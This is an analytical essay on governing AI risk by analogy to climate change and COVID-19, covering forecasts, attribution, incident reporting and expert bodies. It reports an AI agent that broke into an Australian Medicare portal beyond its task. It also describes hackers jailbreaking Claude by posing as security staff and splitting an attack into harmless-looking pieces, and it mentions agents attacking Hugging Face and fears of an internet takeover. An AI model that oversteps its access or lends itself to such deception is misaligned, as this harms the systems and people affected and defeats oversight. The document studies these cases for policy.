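The longest horizons are also the least certain. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also skips some models and measures others late, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon describes tasks that a model fails half the time, which is too unreliable for many uses. Still, on any of these estimates, AI would change greatly during a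 negotiation as long as the one for the Pandemic Agreement.

### Forecasts from 2028 to 2050

People can't tell from a growth rate when AI will become dangerous, so they turn to forecasts, which vary widely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AI would count as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

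Other forecasts are much earlier. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimate in July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median in *METR Time Horizons* is three years from early 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was roughly a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

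These forecasts differ partly because they cover different achievements and partly because forecasters disagree about the technology itself. None of the dates is a forecast of catastrophe, because a very capable AI system might do no serious harm, and a less capable one could help someone cause a great deal of harm.

The spread of forecasts lets people accurately quote a real one that suits their policy. Someone who wants emergency controls can cite 2028, and so can someone who wants the United States to develop advanced AI before China. An official who would rather wait can cite 2050. The choice of date also changes the estimated cost of the harm. At Nordhaus's discount rate, $1 million of damage is worth about $900,000 today if it comes in 2028 and about $277,000 if it comes in 2050.

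In climate politics, people disagree less about speed because nearly everyone accepts the same measured rate of warming, even if they disagree about how much damage it will do. In an outbreak, people can usually agree within weeks on how fast the disease is spreading, because they can count cases. AI forecasts can stay unresolved for decades. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

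People who warn of a disaster by 2028 may find it harder to be taken seriously in 2029 if nothing has happened. But expecting AGI later doesn't justify waiting to prepare for it. A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2050 can still think there is a substantial chance of it by 2035, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

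Giving a date for the harm suggests that AI becomes dangerous at a single moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view of AI risk, in which one abrupt event causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to pursue a goal of its own. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

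She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and people no longer trust their institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

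Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. The comparison is weak because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, where scientists can measure it, while lost jobs, faked videos and hacked refrigerators do not add up to a single quantity. Societies can also repair some of the damage between shocks. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work.

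Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity makes her account more realistic, and proposes monitoring for early signs of instability. Monitors would still need to know which signs matter, and climate scientists took decades to work that out for a physical system.

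Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument that doesn't depend on a final shock. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that these depend on. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to consider people's interests. That reason weakens if AI does the work. The losses may reinforce each other, for instance when companies that grew rich through automation use their money to push for laws that favour more of it. The loss of human influence could become irreversible even if no AI system seizes power.

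The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises several objections to this argument. People would still own capital after their wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. A few owners and officials might end up with most of the power, but that is different from all of humanity losing it. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies are also few enough to coordinate once they see the danger. The post's guess is that disempowerment of everyone is about 10 times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, if developers can make AI do what they intend.

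These are good objections to the claim that everyone would lose power, but they rely heavily on formal ownership. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend them. People would also depend on the state to protect their investments when the state needed them less. And rule by a few owners would still be a disaster for most people.

The post also raises the objection that if the danger grows slowly, people can respond later, when they understand it better and have AI to help. The Montreal Protocol gives this view some support, since governments acted 13 years after the first scientific warning. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Disempowerment also poses a problem of its own. People respond to danger with votes, strikes and spending, and these are the forms of influence they would be losing, so waiting is reasonable only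 while they still work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. slide towards disaster without effective opposition. Feedback in these scenarios makes each problem worse, and protest, regulation or a change of public mood never slows it. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI exists, because people react to what they think is coming, much as customers can make a bank fail by believing it will. He calls an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

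The surge of fear in September 2026 fits Jedlička's account, since it followed a warning rather than a catastrophe. His description of Kasirzadeh is a little too strong, because citizens in her account do resist surveillance, though governments respond by increasing it. He is right that scenarios without successful opposition are incomplete. But opposition can also be too weak, as decades of campaigning on climate change show.

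### Which AI risks creep and which strike

Chin compares six catastrophic AI risks by how they would unfold and pairs each with an event from history. For a sudden loss of control, he chooses the Chilean coup of September 1973. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent, yet the armed forces overthrew him in a day. There had been a warning in June, when some army units tried and failed to remove him.

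Chin's example of gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. One very large sell order set off further selling by automated trading programs. American share indices fell, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value, and recovered within half an hour. The fall took minutes, but the shift to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. The quick recovery makes it a mild example, since Chin is concerned with harm that people can't easily undo.

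The table sorts the main AI risks in this way.

| Pathway | AI risks | How the danger develops | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | Gradual disempowerment, declining trust in information, emissions from data centres | Over years, with no obvious moment to act | Climate change |
| Strike | A virus made with AI's help, a major cyberattack, a sudden loss of control | Over hours to months once it begins | COVID-19 |
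| Creep, then strike | Growing dependence on AI in finance, power grids or armed forces, followed by a failure | Unnoticed for years, then within minutes or days | The Flash Crash |

Some risks could belong in more than one row. Rivalry between the United States and China might build for years before a small incident led to war. Even the risks in the second row have a slow stage, because models must first become capable enough to cause harm, and tests can give warning during that time.

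Each pathway calls for different measures. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe through central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. Chin says developers would have to stop before a model became dangerously skilled at AI research. Accumulative risk needs many bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find. This risk is harder to deal with at the source because customers want the same general abilities that displace workers.

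After the Flash Crash, for example, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly. Like the French heat plan, these pauses limit the damage without removing the cause, since the market still depends on automated trading.

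## Who can be blamed for the threat

Almost five months after the Flash Crash, American regulators concluded that a mutual fund company's large sell order had set it off. In 2015, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash by placing huge orders he never meant to complete. He pleaded guilty, but economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

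Attribution means establishing what caused a harm, who did it and who is responsible for it. The person who did it may not be the one responsible. If a lorry driver falls asleep and hits a car after his employer made him work all night, the driver did the harm, but the employer may be responsible. The table shows how well people can answer each question for climate change, COVID-19 and two kinds of AI incident.

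| | What caused the harm? | Who did it? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Clear for warming, a matter of odds for a single heatwave | Billions of people and companies, in unequal shares | In principle, states that fail to control emissions |
| COVID-19 | A virus, whose origin is still uncertain | Perhaps nobody | Governments blame each other |
| An AI agent acting against its developer's wishes | Usually clear from the developer's logs | A model, without any person intending the harm | Unclear in criminal law |
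| A hacker using AI | Often clear | Hard to prove, especially if the hacker downloaded the model | The hacker, if anyone can find them |

### The odds of a heatwave

Heatwaves and floods happened before people warmed the climate, so scientists can rarely say that a particular one would not have occurred otherwise. Instead, as the US National Academies explain, they usually estimate how much warming changed the odds. This is called event attribution. Scientists define an event, such as a week above a certain temperature in one region, and use weather records and climate models to estimate two probabilities. P1 is the event's probability in a given year with human-caused warming, and P0 is its probability without it. Two formulas compare them:

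probability ratio = P1 ÷ P0

attributable fraction = 1 − (P0 ÷ P1)

Suppose a heatwave used to have a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any year and now has a 1 in 10 chance. The probability ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10, and the attributable fraction is 1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.1) = 0.9. Over a century, the old climate would produce about one such heatwave and the new climate about ten. Warming therefore accounts for about nine of the ten, but we can't identify which nine. Stephenson (2020) warns that even a high probability ratio does not show that warming caused a particular event.

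An attributable fraction of 90 per cent describes how much more likely warming made a heatwave, not how much of the heat it supplied. A heatwave that reached 40°C might still have reached 38.5°C without warming. This distinction confused people after the Russian heatwave of 2010, when one team attributed most of the heat to natural variation and another found that the temperature record would probably not have been broken without warming. In 2012, Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that both could be right, because the first team had studied how hot it was and the second how likely such heat had become.

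The first successful study of this kind examined the European heatwave of 2003. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes how the researchers ran climate models with and without human influence and counted how often summers were more than 1.6°C above average. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk, which makes the attributable fraction at least one half. This matters in civil courts, which often ask whether something more likely than not caused a harm.

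Blame for climate change is hard to assign. In 2014, Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 fossil fuel and cement producers, but most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel. A government that blames emitters is therefore also blaming its own voters, who are among the people it must persuade to accept climate change as a security threat.

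Many emitters contribute to climate change, so Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for only part of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake. He asked for 0.47 per cent, his estimate of RWE's share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025, a German court dismissed the case because the flood risk to his house was too low, but it held that large emitters could be liable in principle.

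### What states owe for the climate

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. The judges adopted it unanimously, according to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025). Participants in the case had used "attribution" both in the climate scientists' sense of weighing the causes of an event and in the legal sense of treating an act or failure to act as a particular state's own.

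The court held that a state acts wrongfully if it breaks its obligations, including the duty to take the measures within its power to prevent significant harm to the climate, and not merely by emitting greenhouse gases. A state can breach that duty by regulating private companies weakly, subsidising fossil fuels or licensing companies to look for them. This avoids much of the difficulty of having many emitters, because nobody has to show that a company acted on the state's behalf. An injured state can also bring a claim against one polluting state without suing all the others.

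To get compensation, the injured state also has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. The International Court of Justice found that this is possible for climate change, which some participants had denied, but that courts should not presume it, as others had argued they should. The court separated the question of whether warming caused the event, which science can often help to answer, from the question of how much of the damage a particular state caused, which courts have to decide case by case.

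A rough calculation shows how the two steps might combine. If the heatwave in the earlier example cost a country $1 billion, and another state's wrongful conduct had caused 2 per cent of global warming, that state's share would be $1 billion × 0.9 × 0.02 = $18 million. A court might not accept this, because the calculation treats a change in the odds as a share of the damage and assumes that damage rises in proportion to emissions. Someone would also have to separate the state's wrongful emissions from its lawful ones.

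The International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change isn't binding, though IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) says it carries significant legal and moral authority. On 20 May 2026, the UN General Assembly backed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The eight opponents included the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026). The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reports that major emitters had already pressed for weaker wording.

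When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they deliberately avoided the question of blame by declaring that its article on climate losses gave no basis for liability or compensation. The International Court of Justice found that this did not set aside the general law on state responsibility. Still, countries made faster progress in the five years after they agreed not to discuss blame than in the next five. Other things changed too, but the Paris Agreement shows that governments can cooperate on a danger without settling who is at fault.

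### The origin of COVID-19

Viruses have no intentions, and scientists could start work on COVID-19 without blaming anyone. Whether a vaccine worked did not depend on where the virus came from. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, less than two weeks after Wuhan first announced cases, and laboratories abroad used it to design tests and vaccines.

But people do want to know whom to blame, and in a pandemic they tend to look to the state where it began. In 2021, the WHO set up an advisory group of 27 scientists to study the question. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) sets out the group's conclusions on four possible explanations:

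- **Spread from animals:** Most of the available evidence supports this, with bats or another animal passing the virus to people. The Huanan market in Wuhan played a significant role in early spread, but the first infection may have happened elsewhere.
- **A laboratory accident:** The group could neither confirm this nor rule it out, because it did not have the information it needed.
- **Imported frozen food:** No new evidence had emerged to support this.
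- **Deliberate manipulation in a laboratory, followed by a leak:** The group found no scientific evidence that favoured this over natural evolution.

The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety in the city's laboratories. China had not shared them, according to a WHO news release (2025). The advisory group had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including data behind government reports, and did not receive everything it needed. Politics may have affected the group too. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth scientist resigned two weeks before publication.

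The dispute damaged cooperation well before that report. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the outbreak. The next month, China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing, though many Australians saw the tariffs as punishment. That spring, the American quarrel with the WHO over China also delayed the UN Security Council's first resolution on the pandemic. In 2021, China rejected a WHO plan for further research that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

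After so many accusations, the Chinese government could read a request for laboratory records as an attempt to prove its guilt, which gave it a reason to withhold the records. But the accusations don't explain all of its secrecy. In the first days of January 2020, before any foreign government had blamed China, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease.

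The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025) links the dispute over COVID's origin to poorer preparation for the next pandemic. The origin affects which precautions deserve priority, since one explanation points to the wildlife trade and another to laboratory safety. But governments could tighten rules on both without waiting for an answer. Although the dispute made cooperation harder, it did not end it, since governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement a month before the report came out.

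### An AI agent in Medicare's files

Harm from frontier AI should be easier to attribute than harm from climate change or a pandemic. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they usually keep detailed logs of what those models do. In the summer of 2026, however, an Australian government agency did not know that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems.

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent got the server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI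 said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

The emails that the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the information travelled:

- **19 June:** The agent broke into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI sent an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, 29 days after it had recorded the breach.
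- **11 September:** Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived.
- **24 September:** Australians learned of the breach from their prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His deputy had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email arrived.

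OpenAI could establish what had happened and which agent did it only after searching its own records. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have known. This puts a government in a weak position, because the company that may be at fault also holds most of the evidence. OpenAI had also decided which week of the Hugging Face attack outside investigators could examine.

It was less clear who was responsible. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no existing law, and that the police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking offences generally require a person who intends to gain access and knows they don't have permission, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in. Australia's home affairs minister said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was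 loaded".

A government review recommended that officials consider a new offence of failure to prevent harm. According to UA.News, it could apply to a company that developed a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to climate change. In both cases, the accused is at fault for not taking enough care, so nobody has to prove they intended the damage.

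### Spies and downloaded models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

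Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, blocking accounts as it identified them and telling the organisations affected. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. China denied involvement. Security researchers complained that the report contained none of the usual technical evidence, such as internet addresses or samples of malicious code, that would let others check the claim.

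Anthropic could see from its logs which accounts gave the instructions and what the model did. Connecting those accounts to a government takes other evidence, such as the choice of targets or similarities to earlier attacks, and hackers can fake some of it. Outsiders have to trust the company on both points. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI knew whose agent it was, and nobody suspected a foreign state.

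Anthropic could catch these hackers only because they used its servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model, even though Meta's rules forbade military use. Reuters learned about it because the researchers had published papers on their work, which a criminal group would be unlikely to do.

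The Chinese company Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI have proposed sorting models into three groups before release, according to a commentary by Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin in Delo, a Slovenian newspaper. Safe models would be free to download, riskier ones would be open only to vetted researchers at first, and developers would hold back the riskiest until a review was complete. This could limit the number of dangerous models whose users nobody can trace, but it would not affect models already downloaded.

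### Duties to report incidents

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, so that officials don't have to depend on goodwill. The rules are recent and vary considerably.

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay by law, and 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
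| California | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| United States as a whole | Nothing specific to AI | None |
| Australia | Nothing yet | Not decided |

These laws would probably not have covered the Medicare breach even if they had applied in Australia. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the European definition covers harms such as deaths and serious damage to infrastructure or property. An agent reading some statistics without permission does little damage, but the incident is a useful warning of what a more capable agent might do. Air safety investigators learn a lot from near misses for the same reason.

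The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. A 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before the company recorded the breach, and it gives companies little reason to look harder for incidents. Ordinary data breach laws usually put the duty to report on the attacked organisation, which in this case had noticed nothing.

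Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord several American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. In China, the government has much more power over companies, but many leading technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Those gaps would limit what either country could send through the incident channel Washington proposed.

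Australia's prime minister accepted all 18 recommendations of the government review on 10 November. One is for officials to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a new regulator that can fine companies and test models independently. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty yet. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check its account of the breach.

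### Whether a culprit helps

Many people think a danger gets more attention when they can blame a human enemy for it. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the Goldstein effect, after the traitor whose face people shout at in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. After the September 2001 attacks, Americans could picture Osama bin Laden, but climate change gave them nobody similar to hate. Sunstein gives this as only one of several reasons Americans reacted more strongly to terrorism than to climate change. Another is that fighting terrorism seemed to cost less.

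The Medicare breach gives the idea some support. It harmed no patients, and ministers called its impact minor, yet the government promised a regulator and considered criminal penalties within seven weeks of announcing the breach. A foreign company with a famous chief executive was easy to blame. But Australia was already working on national AI standards and had recently fought other technology companies over social media, so it might have acted anyway.

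An Australian case suggests that lawmakers don't need an identified perpetrator to act. In September 2022, someone stole the data of about 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus. Two months later, parliament raised the maximum penalty for serious privacy breaches to at least A$50 million, although police had not identified the main hacker. Optus was subject to Australian law and should have protected the data. An AI developer could likewise be blamed even if nobody finds the person who misused its model.

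COVID-19 is stronger evidence that governments can act without a culprit, since they closed borders and ordered lockdowns without agreeing on whom to blame. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments got them to stop without treating them as enemies. It probably helped more that the companies were few and easy to find than that they could be blamed. Frontier AI developers are also few, which is a better reason for hope than having someone to blame.

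Naming a culprit can also change what people think the danger is. Within two weeks of Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign, a US House committee asked the company's chief executive to testify. Accusing a Chinese group encouraged Americans to see the case as part of the rivalry with China, although criminals from any country could have deceived the model in the same way. The accusation was fair if the group really was Chinese, but it gave Beijing little reason to help investigate. A refusal to help can last for years, as it has with the investigation into the origins of COVID-19.

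Aviation has a partial solution to the problem that fear of blame discourages people from reporting mistakes. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty. Australia plans to give AI companies some similar protection if they report in time. This works in aviation partly because investigators can take the flight recorders after a crash without the airline's permission. Governments would need the same access to AI developers' logs.

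## What experts can establish and who listens

Investigators can usually explain a plane crash because they have the flight recorders and months to study them. Governments often need advice on a danger long before anyone has such good evidence, so they have to rely on specialists' judgement.

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on expertise in world politics, uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to using their knowledge in policy. When officials are uncertain, these specialists can explain how the problem works, help governments recognise their own interests, and suggest what to negotiate about.

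Specialists also need officials who listen. Haas had earlier studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean Sea. Algeria at first suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry, but became more supportive after environmental specialists gained influence inside its government.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticises later research for concentrating on scientists, when other professionals can form epistemic communities too. For AI, such a community might include security engineers and company staff as well as academics.

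### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess research on climate change. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review published studies, then revise their drafts in response to comments from other experts and from governments. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and received about 78,000 comments.

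Each volume of an IPCC assessment report has a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from member governments meet for a week or more to review the draft line by line, and a sentence stays only if nobody sustains an objection. The scientists who wrote the volume attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full chapters. Governments can therefore weaken or remove a finding, but they can't easily add a false one.

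The scientists also give ordinary words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. In 2001, the IPCC said it was likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013, it said it was "extremely likely" that human influence as a whole had caused most of the warming. In 2021, after more than 30 years of assessing the question, it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

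Government approval can make a summary less informative. In 2014, delegates removed graphs grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, since other countries could have used them in negotiations over who should cut emissions most. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists.

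But agreement about the cause has not led governments to treat climate change as an emergency. In October 2018, they approved an IPCC summary on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" the report. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment, and 2024.

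The IPCC has sometimes damaged its own authority. Its 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no proper scientific basis, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010. Opponents have done more lasting damage. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few American scientists, some of whom had earlier helped the tobacco industry, made well-established climate findings look uncertain. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

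### Advice during COVID-19

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a modelling study suggesting that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. Britain went into lockdown a week later. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and there was no time for anything like the IPCC's procedure.

Advice given this quickly is more likely to be wrong. On 29 February, the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that masks would not protect the public and that health workers needed them. Five weeks later, the government recommended cloth face coverings. The change was reasonable because scientists had learned more about how people without symptoms spread the virus. But officials had also been trying to save scarce masks for hospitals, so people could easily conclude that the first advice was dishonest.

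Trust in scientists fell in the United States between 2020 and 2024. In April 2020, 87 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That share was 73 per cent in October 2023 and 76 per cent in October 2024. From April 2020 to October 2024, it fell from 85 to 66 per cent among Republicans but only from 91 to 88 per cent among Democrats. Surveys by Roy Perlis and colleagues found a larger fall in trust in doctors and hospitals. The share of Americans who trusted them a lot fell from about 72 per cent in April 2020 to 40 per cent in January 2024.

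The party difference suggests that changing advice was not the main cause, because Democrats heard it too. Republican politicians attacked public health officials, and many Republicans also objected to the measures those officials supported. An epidemiologist can estimate how far closing schools will slow a virus, but not how much lost education is worth accepting in return. When politicians said they were "following the science", they made scientists look responsible for that choice.

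This loss of trust was not universal. In Wellcome Trust surveys of more than 100 countries, the share of people who trusted science a lot rose by about nine percentage points between 2018 and 2020. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 and found fairly high trust in scientists in most countries.

Honesty about uncertainty may help experts keep the public's trust. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States different descriptions of a possible COVID-19 vaccine. Descriptions that disclosed its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague, reassuring descriptions reduced trust without making people more willing to take it. Experts who admit what they don't know about AI may therefore win less support for immediate measures but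 keep their influence longer.

### Two expert bodies on AI

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific review of AI. The result was the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by Yoshua Bengio and written by over 100 independent experts. A second edition followed in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment but had no line-by-line veto. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, according to Time.

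The 2026 edition covers misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society. It concludes that AI systems then in use showed early signs of some abilities that could lead to loss of control, but not at a dangerous level, and that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It makes no policy recommendations. The report came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows how an annual review can miss a major event.

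In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Its mandate is to document what scientists agree and disagree about, without prescribing policy. The 40 members serve in their personal capacity and include two Americans and two Chinese. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

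The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months later, and plans a full one for 2027. The panel found that AI abilities are improving faster than people can measure or govern them. It warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. On loss of control, it wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that cases of agents disobeying them are accumulating.

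The IPCC found that people are warming the planet and measured by how much, whereas the UN panel on AI described a danger that nobody can yet rule out. The panel's finding may justify caution, but it gives officials much less idea of how large the danger is. The panel also claims only "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

Governments don't approve either body's findings, so neither body is quite what Chatonsky wanted. Skipping that approval makes both reports faster to publish and harder to dilute, but also easier for governments to ignore. Bengio leads both, and his reputation as a scientist makes the reports more credible, but he has warned publicly of catastrophe, so people who distrust him may dismiss them.

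When the panel's report came out, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). Ressa was less sure that knowledge would be enough, and asked in an interview with UN News (2026) whether the UN's member states would act.

### Warnings from people who build AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and more joined later. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow beyond anyone's capacity to understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

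The signatories disagreed about whether anyone should slow down, and they did not ask anyone to do so yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites rough estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google's AI division had signed the letter. These shares are too low for the letter to represent the opinion of AI company staff in general. The employees who didn't sign may not have disagreed with it, since many may not have seen it or may have preferred not to take a public position.

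Signing the 2026 letter took less courage than speaking out did in 2024. That year, 13 current and former employees of AI companies demanded a right to warn the public, and six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording.

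Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was improving much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

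Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

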